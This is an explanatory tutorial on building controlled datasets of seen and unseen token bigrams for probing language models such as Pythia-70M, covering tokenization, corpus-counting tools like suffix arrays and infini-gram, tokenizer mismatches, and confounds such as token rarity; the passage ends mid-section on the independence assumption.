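# Building controlled datasets of seen and unseen bigrams from training-corpus counts

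## What a set of seen and unseen bigrams is meant to show

A bigram is an ordered pair of adjacent items in a text. For a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, the items are tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a string of bytes. In a set of seen and unseen bigrams, each token pair is labelled "seen" if it occurred in the model's training text and "unseen" if it did not. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks build these sets to find out whether a model processes seen pairs differently from unseen ones.

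Labeling bigrams as seen or unseen is mostly counting. But pairs that occur in a large body of text also differ in several other ways from pairs that don't. Any of those differences could produce the result a researcher hopes to find, so most of the work goes into ruling them out.

### Tokens, and where a vocabulary comes from

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, and many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted this method from a data-compression algorithm. It starts with every word split into single characters, plus an end-of-word mark. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and repeats this for a number of merges the researcher sets in advance. Frequent words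 end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces.

Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges then join "r" with the end-of-word mark, "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with the "r" that ends a word. With these merges, "lower", which is not in the dictionary, splits into "low" and "er".

Many later tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters so that they can encode any text. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) breaks down into 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. In such vocabularies, a word's token usually includes the space before it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and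 "vard" without one. A bigram therefore need not be a pair of words, since (Har, vard) is a bigram within a single name.

### A small transformer, its activations, and a probe

Pythia-70M is small enough to serve as a worked example. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released it in *Pythia* as the smallest of eight model sizes, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. It represents each token as an embedding, a list of 512 numbers learned in training, and passes this list through six layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this total to compute a probability for every possible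 next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

When the input contains the pair (a, b), the combination can first affect the model's activations at the position of b, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the neurons of the first MLP depend only on the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues note. If those neurons separate seen pairs from unseen ones, they do so based on b alone.

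A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations. To probe for familiarity, the researcher runs many pairs through the model, records the activations at the second token, trains the probe on some of the pairs to output "seen" or "unseen", and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations differ between the two groups, but it doesn't show what the difference is. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may only be detecting people, because few random tokens have to do with a person.

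There is decent evidence that models hold information about particular pairs. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that during training, models' predictions first approached the overall frequencies of tokens, then the probabilities of bigrams, and only later became more nuanced. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a related pattern in Pythia models, which got better early in training, and then worse, at predicting artificial text with only the unigram or bigram statistics of the training data.

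*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searches fully trained models for a subset of parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia-70M, the search found a subnetwork whose surprisals (the negative log-probabilities of the tokens that actually come next) correlate at 0.961 with those of a plain bigram model. The complete Pythia-70M correlates at 0.737 and the billion-parameter version at 0.632, so the smallest model stays closest to bigram statistics. The subnetworks level off at roughly ten million parameters whatever the size of the model, and Pythia-70M has only 18.9 million parameters outside its embeddings. However, some of the subnetworks' fit comes from the search itself, since Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high correlations in randomly initialized models, particularly after adding trained embeddings.

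Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", looking for neurons that activate on the compound but not when either word appears with other words. They found many that were almost perfect on the probing data. In wider text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated sequences. For example, one neuron in Pythia-70M activates on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Still, the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. So models do detect particular pairs, at least when the pair is an established phrase, but these results don't show what happens with a pair that never occurred in the training corpus.

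### What else could explain a difference

If a probe separates seen from unseen pairs in Pythia-70M, the hoped-for explanation is that training on a pair changed the parameters in a way that shows up in the activations when the pair appears again. At least three less interesting explanations are also possible.

Token rarity is the most dangerous of these confounds. Suppose "social security" is a seen pair and "FFIRMED" followed by some equally obscure fragment is an unseen one. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searched language models for under-trained tokens, which are so rare in training that their embeddings barely changed. It found very few in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model that shares Pythia's tokenizer, and "FFIRMED" turned up most consistently. The embedding of such a token can differ greatly from that of "security", whatever token is next to it. Given a few thousand pairs of these two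 kinds, a probe could score very well by detecting the rarity of single tokens, even if the model retained nothing about pairs.

Activations do carry this kind of information. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that language models encode a unigram prior, a baseline prediction that follows each token's overall frequency. Simple properties of the activations can also correlate with training history. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that probes can distinguish early training material from late, and checked whether simple statistics might explain this. At several token positions where the probe worked best, the activation vectors of the two groups differed in length, by 4.5 percent in one case.

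Rarity can also make a model's internals look different when the computation is probably the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) sorted Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training corpus and gave five models a copying task with tokens from each band. For each band they extracted circuits, the sets of internal connections that suffice for the task. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for different bands. Token frequency alone is therefore likely to produce some differences in a model's internals between familiar and obscure pairs.

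Seen and unseen bigrams can also differ in whether they make sense. "Social security" is a grammatical phrase with a meaning, but most random combinations of tokens are neither grammatical nor meaningful. A model might therefore respond to an unseen bigram because it is nonsense, not because it is new, and the two are hard to separate in natural text. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) collected 9,396 English phrases with two adjectives before a noun and looked up the adjective pairs in Pythia's training corpus. Only 39 were missing. In a corpus that large, most sensible pairs of ordinary words have already occurred, so the unseen pairs tend to be obscure or meaningless.

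The opposite confusion is also possible, since a model can treat a sensible pair as familiar the first time it appears. Jumelet and colleagues went back to earlier stages of Pythia's training, when many more of the pairs had not yet come up, and measured how often the model gave the natural order ("large wooden box") a higher probability than the swapped one. For pairs that had not yet occurred, it did so in up to about 85 percent of cases. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) gave larger models a context that determines the answer to questions such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. All but one model did as well on adjective–noun pairs with a corpus count of zero as on frequent ones, though only six of the 28 pairs tested had a count of zero.

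In an artificial language, a researcher can ensure that unseen bigrams are grammatical and made of common tokens. In the one that *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes, any of 50 tokens of type M can precede any of 50 tokens of type N, and each token in the held-out pairs occurs many times in other combinations. In natural text, a researcher has to search for such pairs.

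The last rival is the tokenizer itself. In the toy vocabulary above, "lo" and "w" are both tokens, but "lo" never stands directly before "w" in any encoded text, because the tokenizer always fuses them into "low". The pair has a count of zero while the letters it spells are everywhere. A researcher who feeds these two tokens to a model directly is giving it an input that ordinary text cannot produce, and an unusual response may have to do with that alone. (A pair that the tokenizer itself produces from the text the two tokens spell is a canonical pair.)

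### Why the corpus has to be public

A bigram is "unseen" only relative to a particular body of text, and for most well-known models nobody outside the developer can check whether a bigram appeared in the training data. Ross and colleagues studied models such as Llama 3, whose training data were undisclosed, so they used counts from C4, a public web corpus, as a stand-in. Of the 798 pairs in their larger dataset, 180 never occur in C4. Many of these were probably new to the models too, but Ross and colleagues could not confirm it.

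The claim can be checked for Pythia. Its training text is the Pile, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe in *The Pile* as 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Much of it is web pages and books, and the rest includes biomedical articles, court opinions, program code and Enron emails. Gao and colleagues repeat the sources they consider better, so English Wikipedia appears three times. A count should include these repetitions because the model was trained on them. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) also used the Pile to train the tokenizer, a new byte-pair encoding described in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. It has the same vocabulary size as GPT-2's and extra tokens for runs of spaces. Biderman and colleagues trained all their models on the data in the same order, saved each one at 154 points, and published tools to reconstruct what it had processed by any of those points. These tools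 matter because the standard models did not process quite all of the Pile.

### Three counts

The unigram count c(a) is the number of times the token a occurs in the training corpus. The pair count c(a, b) is the number of times b directly follows a. A pair is seen if c(a, b) is above zero and unseen if it is zero.

Neither number reveals whether a pair count is high or low for the tokens involved. For that one needs the expected count, the pair count that would arise if tokens combined independently. The token a occurs c(a) times. If the next token did not depend on a, it would be b in a share c(b)/N of those cases, where N is the number of tokens in the corpus. Hence

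expected count of (a, b) = c(a) × c(b) / N

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of its count to its expected count. It is zero when the pair occurs exactly as often as chance predicts and positive when it occurs more often. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the same measure, written with probabilities instead of counts, to pick 1,500 strongly associated word pairs for probing. PMI is undefined for unseen pairs because zero has no logarithm, but the expected count still indicates how surprising a count of zero is.

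The counts in this table are invented for illustration. In this example, each word is a single token and N is 300 billion, about the number of tokens in Pythia's training run.

| Pair | c(a) | c(b) | Expected count | Pair count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (social, security) | 50,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 |
| (FFIRMED, obscure fragment) | 300 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| (marble, Tuesday) | 1,500,000 | 6,000,000 | 30 | 0 |

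"Social security" occurs 300 times as often as expected by chance, a PMI of 5.7 with natural logarithms. The zero count for the "FFIRMED" pair is almost uninformative, because under independence we would expect one occurrence in a million corpora of this size. The zero count for (marble, Tuesday) is informative because both tokens are common enough that we would expect 30 occurrences by chance.

Suppose a rule uses no information from the model and labels a pair unseen whenever its rarer token occurs fewer than 100,000 times. It gets "social security" and the "FFIRMED" pair right and fails only on (marble, Tuesday). A set with hardly any pairs like (marble, Tuesday) will make almost any probe look good. Even that pair controls only for rarity, since it is still an odd phrase.

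### The steps in building a set

1. Count tokens and pairs in the text the model trained on, usually with a count index, a data structure that returns the number of occurrences of any sequence. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) built one over the Pile in Pythia's own tokenization.
2. Sort the pairs into frequent, rare and absent, and decide how much a count of zero is worth.
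3. Remove the pairs that the tokenizer would never produce.
4. Match the seen and unseen groups so that their tokens are about equally common.
5. Put the pairs into context and divide them into training and test items for the probe.
6. Check how well a classifier does on token frequency alone, without the activations.
7. Where the budget allows, train a small model with chosen pairs withheld from its text.

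## Counting bigrams in the text the model was trained on

To label a pair as seen or unseen for Pythia-70M, a researcher needs c(a, b) in the text the model was trained on, tokenized with the model's own tokenizer. Public counts exist for many corpora, but most come from a slightly different version of the text or from another model's tokenizer, and a researcher can't spot the mismatch by looking at the counts. Counting methods also differ in how well they can establish that a pair is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present.

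### A table of all pairs

The most direct way is to read the corpus once and fill in a table with a row for every first token and a column for every second token. For each token in the text, the program adds one to the cell for that token and its successor. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion cells. At four bytes per cell, the table takes 10 GB, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Pairs whose cells still hold zero at the end are absent from the corpus. The unigram counts don't need to be counted separately, because each row sums to c(a), apart from the odd occurrence at the very end of a text, which has no successor.

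The corpus is much bigger than the table. Each Pythia token ID fits in two bytes, so 300 billion tokens take up about 600 GB. Several machines can each count part of the corpus, because the resulting tables can be added together.

Confirm Labs' *bigrams* is a finished table of this kind for the Pile, with one row per pair that gives the two token IDs and the count. The counts go down to 1, so a pair without a row should have a count of zero. No count in the host site's preview exceeds five, so rare pairs probably make up most of the table. The largest count, 2.38 billion, fits in an unsigned four-byte counter, which goes up to about 4.29 billion. A signed one overflows at 2.15 billion and would give the most common pair a negative count. On a larger corpus, eight-byte counters (20 GB in total) are safer.

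Confirm Solutions' *A catalog of several millions tasks Pythia can do*, the code repository behind the table, describes how its developers built the table. They also wanted to count trigrams, sequences of three tokens, but a full trigram table would have 125 trillion cells, so they recorded only the sequences that occur. They divided the data into 64 groups by first token, so that all occurrences of a sequence were in the same group, and counted each group separately. The run took about three hours on a machine with 64 processor cores and 512 GB of memory.

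Before treating missing rows as zero counts, a researcher should add up the count column. According to the repository, the corpus has 1,650 files, the first of which has about 112.5 million tokens. If the others were the same size, the total would be roughly 186 billion tokens, but Biderman and colleagues give 207 billion for this version of the Pile. Variation in file size may explain the difference. But if the counts add up to much less than the size of the corpus, some of the text is missing and some of the zeros are wrong.

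A companion table, *pile top bigrams*, is useful for checking a counting program. It lists tokens whose most common successor follows them at least half the time, along with that successor. "United" occurs 28.7 million times, and "States" follows it 22.7 million times, a share of 0.79. (Given "United" alone, Pythia-70M assigns "States" a probability of 0.64.) A program that gets very different counts on the same text has a bug. The table can't be used to find absent pairs because it lists only one successor per token.

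It also shows why lookups should use token numbers rather than spelling. "http" appears in it twice, as token 2,413 with 27.7 million occurrences and as token 3,944 with 12.0 million. Presumably one of them includes a leading space that the display leaves out.

### Suffix arrays

A full table is impractical for sequences longer than two tokens, and it doesn't record where each pair occurred. A suffix array handles longer sequences and keeps those locations. A suffix is the text from some position in the corpus to the end, and the array lists all these positions, sorted by the text that starts there.

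Take a corpus of eight tokens, "the cat saw the dog and the cat", with each word as one token. It has eight suffixes. In alphabetical order they look like this (the last column is for later):

| Rank | Starts at token | Suffix | Token before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat | dog |
| 2 | 8 | cat | the |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat | the |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat | the |
| 5 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat | cat |
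| 6 | 7 | the cat | and |
| 7 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat | (none) |
| 8 | 4 | the dog and the cat | saw |

The suffix array is only the second column (6, 8, 2, 5, 3, 7, 1, 4), because the program can look up the text in the corpus.

Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same pair next to each other. To get c(the, cat), the program only has to find where the block of suffixes beginning with "the cat" starts and ends. It finds each end by binary search, which halves the remaining range at every step. It first checks rank 5, "saw the dog…", which comes before "the cat" alphabetically, so it can rule out ranks 1 to 5. Rank 7 begins with "the cat", so the block starts there or earlier. Rank 6 does too, so the block starts at rank 6. A second search finds the first suffix after the block at rank 8, so the count is 8 − 6 = 2.

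If a pair is absent, both searches return the same rank. "Cat dog" would belong between ranks 2 and 3, so both return 3, and the count is 3 − 3 = 0. This count is exact, rather than an estimate from a sample, because the program checks the only place in the sorted list where the pair could be.

With 300 billion suffixes instead of eight, each search needs fewer than 40 steps. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to corpora of trillions of tokens. Its index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a position in the sorted list. Counting a pair in the Pile took 13 milliseconds on average. A separator between documents prevents the last token of one and the first token of the next from being counted as a pair.

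Checking 100,000 candidate pairs with a suffix array takes about 22 minutes at 13 milliseconds each, but checking all 2.5 billion possible pairs would take more than a year. So a suffix array works well for checking an existing list of candidates, but a table is better for finding absent pairs among all the possibilities. The suffix array also returns the position of every occurrence. If a pair has a count of 2, the researcher can read both passages and see whether they are ordinary sentences or garbled text from a broken file.

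### A compressed index of strings

infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* gives access to a more compact kind of index, the FM-index. It works with characters instead of tokens, but the same toy corpus illustrates the idea.

An FM-index uses the last column of the table, which holds the token before each suffix. To get c(the, cat), the program finds the suffixes that begin with "cat", at ranks 2 and 3, and counts how many have "the" in the last column. Both do, so the count is 2. For c(cat, dog), the only suffix that begins with "dog" has "the" before it, so the count is 0. For longer queries, the program works from right to left, adding one token at each step. The column compresses well because similar tokens tend to precede the same word, which produces many repetitions, such as "the" at ranks 2 to 4. The program can also reconstruct the original text from this column, and the index needs to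 store only a fraction of the positions.

The infini-gram mini index of the Pile's training set takes up 588 GB for 1,308 GB of text, while the infini-gram index of the same documents takes up 2.5 TiB, more than four times as much. (The text is far larger than the Pile's basic size, so it very likely includes the repeated sources.) However, infini-gram mini is slower. In its developers' examples, counting "University of Washington" takes between half and three quarters of a second in corpora much larger than the Pile.

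The index works with characters, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer and can be used for any model trained on the text. But a string can occur more often than the token pair that spells it. For example, the string " in a" also occurs at the start of " in all" and " in any", where the token after " in" may be the whole word "all" or "any". The pair (lo, w) from the toy vocabulary is an extreme case, because its count is zero however often the string "low" occurs.

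The string count for a pair of tokens can be too high but never too low, because wherever the pair occurs in the tokenized text, its string occurs in the original text. If the string " marble Tuesday" has a count of zero, then so does the pair, whatever the tokenizer. This holds as long as the indexed text is the training text and the tokenizer doesn't alter characters before splitting the text. If the string count is above zero, only a count of tokens can show whether the pair occurs. A string search also can't find some pairs, because byte-based vocabularies contain tokens that are only part of a character and so have no spelling to search for.

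### Why counts from another tokenizer do not transfer

The best-known public index of the Pile, infini-gram's, is built from Llama 2 tokens. The list of indexes in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* gives 383 billion of these tokens for the Pile's training set. Pythia's GPT-NeoX tokenizer has a different vocabulary and splits many words in different places, which matters when looking up a pair for Pythia in this index.

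Infini-gram also has two indexes of the Pile's validation set, a small part that its creators held back from training. One has 393.8 million Llama 2 tokens and the other has 383.3 million GPT-2 tokens. Although these totals differ by less than 3 percent, an individual pair of tokens can appear in one index and be absent from the other.

With the toy vocabulary, a bigram's count depends on how many merges the tokenizer applies. After all four merges, "lower" becomes (low, er). A tokenizer that stopped after three, before joining "e" and "r", would split the word into "low", "e" and "r", so (low, er) would have a count of zero no matter how often "lower" occurs. The pair (low, e) occurs in both tokenizations, but it comes only from "lowest" after four merges and from both "lowest" and "lower" after three.

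For two common words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, such as "United States", the counts are probably close. The mismatch matters most in a set of absent pairs, because that is where word fragments and unusual tokens end up. Liu and colleagues built three separate indexes of the Pile instead of converting counts, because the language models they combined their counts with used three different tokenizers.

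A cruder mistake is to query an index with token numbers from a different vocabulary. Infini-gram accepts queries as lists of token numbers, and the same number can stand for different tokens in different vocabularies. Token 13 is a comma for Pythia and a line break for Llama 2, for example. If a researcher sends Pythia's numbers to a Llama 2 index, Infini-gram returns a correct count of an unrelated pair. The web interface also returns the spelling of the tokens it counted, so it's worth checking the spelling on a few queries. The local version doesn't return it.

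### Counting in Pythia's own tokens

The software package *Tokengrams* avoids the mismatch. It builds a suffix array directly on tokenized data, and its instructions use the files that EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, published for the standard Pythia models. The text in these files is already in Pythia's tokens, so the researcher can't choose the wrong tokenizer.

The user downloads the files, builds an index for each and joins the indexes. The developers advise against building a single index over the whole corpus because many systems fail when they map very large tables, such as one of 40 billion tokens, into memory. One function then counts how often a sequence occurs, and another returns how often each token in the vocabulary follows it. Calling the second function once for each of the 50,000 tokens produces the whole table of pairs. A user who needs only pairs can instead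 make a single pass over the same files, which is simpler and needs no index.

In either case, the count should exclude pairs that span two training sequences. Pythia trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The files have "preshuffled" in their name, which suggests that they store these sequences one after another in the order in which the model read them. If so, the last token of one sequence is next to the first token of an unrelated one, although the model never processed the two together. A program that counts every adjacent pair would then add about 146 million false pairs.

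That is only 0.05 percent of all pairs, but it matters for the rare ones. Suppose the invented pair (marble, Tuesday) has an expected count of 30 and a true count of zero. If tokens meet at random at the joins, we would expect 30 × 146 million / 300 billion, or about 0.015, false occurrences, so roughly one in 70 such pairs would appear to have occurred once. The unseen group would lose a few candidates, which does little harm, but the rare group would gain some pairs that the model never saw. A counting program that starts afresh at the beginning of each sequence avoids the error. With a suffix array, the researcher can look up where an occurrence is and discard it if it falls on a join.

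Boundaries between documents need a different treatment. Many training pipelines put an end-of-text token between documents, so no pair spans the boundary. Without that token, the end of a recipe may run into the start of a court opinion inside one training sequence. The resulting pair is meaningless, but the model trained on it, so it is a seen pair under the definition used here. Infini-gram would not count it because it puts separators between documents. Counting end-of-text tokens in Pythia's files would show whether they mark these boundaries. The Pile's training set has 210.6 million documents, so the count should be near that number or near zero.

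### A missing continuation is not always a zero

Infini-gram has a query that returns all tokens that follow a given sequence, with their counts. To find absent pairs that start with "marble", one could query "marble" and list every token missing from the results, but this is reliable only if "marble" occurs at most 1,000 times. For more common sequences, Infini-gram estimates the counts from only 1,000 occurrences, so the results can omit tokens that do follow the sequence.

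Infini-gram's *Python Package* gives examples that show how such estimates can differ from exact counts. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language" occurs 257 times. An exact query finds that "processing" follows it 76 times, and tokens 13 and 297 follow it once each. Another example lowers the limit from 1,000 to 10, which forces the program to estimate. It then returns 96 for "processing" and 32 for token 297, and omits token 13. So one of the two pairs that occurred once now looks absent, and the other looks fairly frequent.

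In a full-sized corpus the error can be much worse. Suppose a first token occurs 28.7 million times, like "United" in the table of top pairs. A sample of 1,000 covers one occurrence in 28,700, so a second token that follows it 10,000 times would be missing from the sample about two times out of three. A researcher who assumed that tokens missing from the sample never follow the first token in the corpus would fill the unseen group with pairs that occur there thousands of times.

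The ordinary count query doesn't have this problem, because its count for a single sequence is always exact, however common the sequence is. A safe procedure is to use the next-token query only to suggest candidate pairs, if at all, and to count each pair individually. Each answer has a field that indicates whether the result is approximate. Users can't raise the limit of 1,000 on the web interface. The local version has no fixed limit, but downloading the index of the Pile costs roughly $240 in transfer fees, and the index would still contain the wrong tokens for Pythia.

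Queries that join two words with AND are also unsuitable. They match words that occur within 100 tokens of each other, in either order, and when a word is common, the count is based on a sample. The developers warn that even a simple query such as "birds AND oil" can return a count of zero.

### Which version of the corpus

"The Pile" can refer to several corpora. Biderman and colleagues trained each size of Pythia twice, once on the standard Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. The resulting models, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-70M-deduped, need separate bigram counts. The deduplicated corpus is much smaller, with about 134 million documents.

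The two are easy to mix up, as the Confirm Labs table shows. Its description says only that the counts are from the Pile, and only the code repository specifies that Confirm Solutions used the deduplicated version. The table therefore fits Pythia-70M-deduped. For the standard model, it can still be used to show that a pair occurs in the corpus, because the full text includes everything in the deduplicated text. It can't be used to show that a pair is absent, because a near-duplicate that Biderman and colleagues removed may contain a pair that doesn't occur in any document they kept.

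For many projects, the easiest solution is to choose the model that matches the existing counts. If the research question doesn't depend on the standard model, a researcher can study Pythia-70M-deduped and use the finished table.

The amount of text the model read also matters. Both versions of Pythia-70M trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the standard model that was slightly less than the whole Pile, so a pair that occurs only in the unread remainder is unseen. The deduplicated model went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times. A pair with a count of 1 in the table may therefore have passed through that model once or twice. Zeros stay zeros, but the counts are not the numbers of times the model met each pair, and a threshold for "frequent" should allow for that. To check how many tokens a set of two-byte files contains, one can divide their total size by two. (Counts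 for an earlier stage of training need the exact order of the data, which is a matter for experiments with checkpoints.)

Copies of the Pile without its copyrighted parts also circulate. Neuronpedia, a website that displays the internal features of language models, uses one called "pile-uncopyrighted" to show what activates features in Pythia-70M-deduped. Such a copy is fine for finding examples, but its zero counts are unreliable because the model was also trained on the missing text. If the missing parts include novels, for instance, pairs that occur mainly in fiction would appear unseen.

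Even a single project can use two versions of a corpus. For their prediction experiments, Liu and colleagues filtered the Pile's training set to remove documents that overlapped with the test data. The filter removed 0.6 percent of all documents and 5.3 percent of those from GitHub, which hosts program code. The public infini-gram index has the same number of documents as the corpus had before filtering, 210,607,728, so it must be unfiltered. Somebody who rebuilt the index by following the paper would get a smaller corpus, in which some bigrams that appear in the public index would have a count of zero, especially bigrams from program code.

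### What is available in late 2026

Pythia remains the best-documented choice for small models, with a finished table and the tokenized training files. A researcher could also index the files with Rusty-DAWG, the tool used to build the index mentioned earlier.

The other obvious candidates are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data. In June 2026, infini-gram offered indexes for several of them. The one for OLMo 2 32B Instruct has 4.6 trillion tokens and includes data from the training stages after the main run. But all the full-sized OLMo indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, like the index of the Pile. Only a sample of 8 billion tokens from Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo models, is available in OLMo's own tokens. These indexes show roughly how common a phrase of whole words is, but they can't establish that a pair of OLMo's tokens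 is absent from the training data.

Counts in the model's own tokens now exist for Olmo 3. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, counted all sequences of up to six tokens in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main training corpus, and announced that they would release the counts. They wanted to feed the counts into a language model as an additional input, so their main table keeps only the 32 most common successors of each sequence, and only for sequences that occur at least 265 times. Nearly all the pairs missing from such a table did occur in the corpus. The intermediate files also have thresholds. Anyone using the release to find absent pairs would first need to check whether it includes a table of pairs with no minimum count and no cap on successors.

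They would also have to check that the corpus is the one the model was trained on. Magnusson and colleagues counted a dataset named dolma3_mix-6T-1025-7B, while Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* gives dolma3_mix-6T-1025 as the training data of both Olmo 3 models. The names suggest closely related mixtures, but a pair that never occurs in one could still occur in the other.

Making a new table for Olmo 3 is possible but takes more memory and processing than for Pythia. The vocabulary has 100,278 tokens, which gives about 10 billion cells. The corpus is about 20 times the size of Pythia's training run, so the counts of the most common pairs would overflow four-byte counters. With eight bytes per cell, the table needs about 80 GB. That fits on a large server, and reading 6 trillion tokens is probably the bigger obstacle.

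Magnusson and colleagues also release small models, starting at 60 million parameters, but these are poor substitutes for Pythia-70M here. Many of them receive information from the corpus counts as input at every position. A probe on such a model could therefore predict whether a pair is common even if training had left no trace of this in the parameters.

| Source of counts | Text | Unit | Can it show that a pair is unseen? |
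|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm Labs | Deduplicated Pile | Pythia tokens | Yes, for Pythia-70M-deduped, if the table is complete |
| *Tokengrams* | Standard Pythia training files | Pythia tokens | Yes, for Pythia-70M, after building an index |
| infini-gram | Standard Pile | Llama 2 tokens | No |
| infini-gram mini | Standard Pile | Characters | Yes, if the string count is zero |
| infini-gram | OLMo 2 training data | Llama 2 tokens | No |
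| Magnusson and colleagues | Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 tokens | Only from counts without cut-offs |

### When the corpus is not public

Much research on the internals of language models uses GPT-2, but OpenAI never published its training text, so researchers can't check whether that text contained a particular bigram. They can only count bigrams in a similar corpus, as Ross and colleagues did with C4 for Llama 3. The label should then name the corpus, as in "absent from C4", because a bigram missing from C4 may still have appeared in the model's training text.

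For GPT-2, the usual substitute for the training data is OpenWebText, a public attempt to recreate it. The *Dataset Card for OpenWebText n-grams* provides counts in GPT-2's tokens, but only for the 246,000 most common sequences of one to six tokens. These counts are enough to choose frequent pairs, but finding absent pairs requires a new count over the full text. This is fairly easy because OpenWebText is much smaller than the Pile.

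When another corpus stands in for the training data, its counts are fairly safe for frequent pairs, since a pair that is common in one large collection of English web text is almost certainly present in another. Zero counts are much less reliable. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the choice of corpus matters. They combined the predictions of several language models with counts from the Pile. This closed 34 percent of the gap to perfect prediction for the largest GPT-2, but only 16 percent for the slightly smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B. They suggest that GPT-Neo may have gained less because it was already trained on the Pile. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with counts from one corpus being a mediocre record of what a model learned from another.

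A zero count is more credible if it holds in several corpora. Infini-gram mini has string indexes of seven web crawls from 2025, about 65 TB of text in total. If a string appears in none of them, GPT-2 very probably never saw it. This test makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes nearly every pair that makes sense, so the remaining unseen pairs are even stranger.

Changing the model is usually better. GPT-Neo has a version with 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It was trained on the Pile and uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, so lists of tokens and much of the code carry over. The public infini-gram index in GPT-2 tokens covers only the Pile's validation set, about a thousandth of the text, so the researcher would still have to tokenize the training set and fill a table of bigram counts. This takes a modest 10 to 20 GB of memory and one pass over the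 text, and it is worth doing to find out whether a bigram with a count of zero is really absent from the training set.

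## Sorting pairs into frequent, rare and absent

Even with correct counts, sorting pairs takes more than choosing cut-offs. A zero is more informative for common tokens than for rare ones, so a researcher needs to know how common the tokens must be before a zero is meaningful. Small counts above zero are also hard to interpret, because a pair can occur in the corpus without having any detectable effect on the model.

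### What chance predicts

Suppose the tokens a and b each occur a million times in a corpus of N = 300 billion tokens, which gives the pair an expected count of 3.3. Under independence, each of the million occurrences of a has a one-in-300,000 chance of being followed by b. The probability that this never happens is

(1 − 1/300,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−3.33) ≈ 0.036

When an event has many opportunities to occur and a tiny probability at each, the Poisson approximation gives a probability of about e^(−E) that it never occurs, where E is the expected count.

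| Occurrences of each token | Expected count | Probability of a zero by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.033 | 97% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 3 million | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10 million | 333 | about 1 in 10^145 |

If the two words in a pair each occur 100,000 times, the pair is likely to be absent by chance, but if each occurs ten million times, its absence must have a cause other than chance.

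If two tokens occur a million times each, the probability that their pair is absent by chance is 3.6 percent. A zero count is then some evidence of another cause if the researcher picked the pair in advance, but hardly any if they found it by searching the table for zeros. A thousand tokens of this frequency form a million ordered pairs, and about 36,000 of those would be absent by chance. For chance to produce less than one zero among 2.5 billion pairs, each pair would need an expected count of about 22, which two equally common tokens reach at 2.6 million occurrences each.

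The size of the corpus matters just as much. Suppose two words each make up one in 4,000 words of a text. In 40 million words, the pair's expected count is 2.5, and there is an 8 percent probability that it will be absent by chance. In 300 billion words, the expected count is 18,750. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) reports that Church and Hanks, who introduced a PMI-like measure for word pairs in 1989, found it hard to establish with confidence that two words occur together less often than chance predicts. Small corpora were probably part of the reason. The Pile is large enough to make this feasible for common tokens.

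### Where the independence assumption fails

The Poisson calculation treats the corpus as if its tokens were shuffled. In real text, tokens cluster by subject and format. Suppose token a occurs only in program code and token b only in court opinions, ten million times each. The formula gives an expected count of 333, but the pair would almost never occur.

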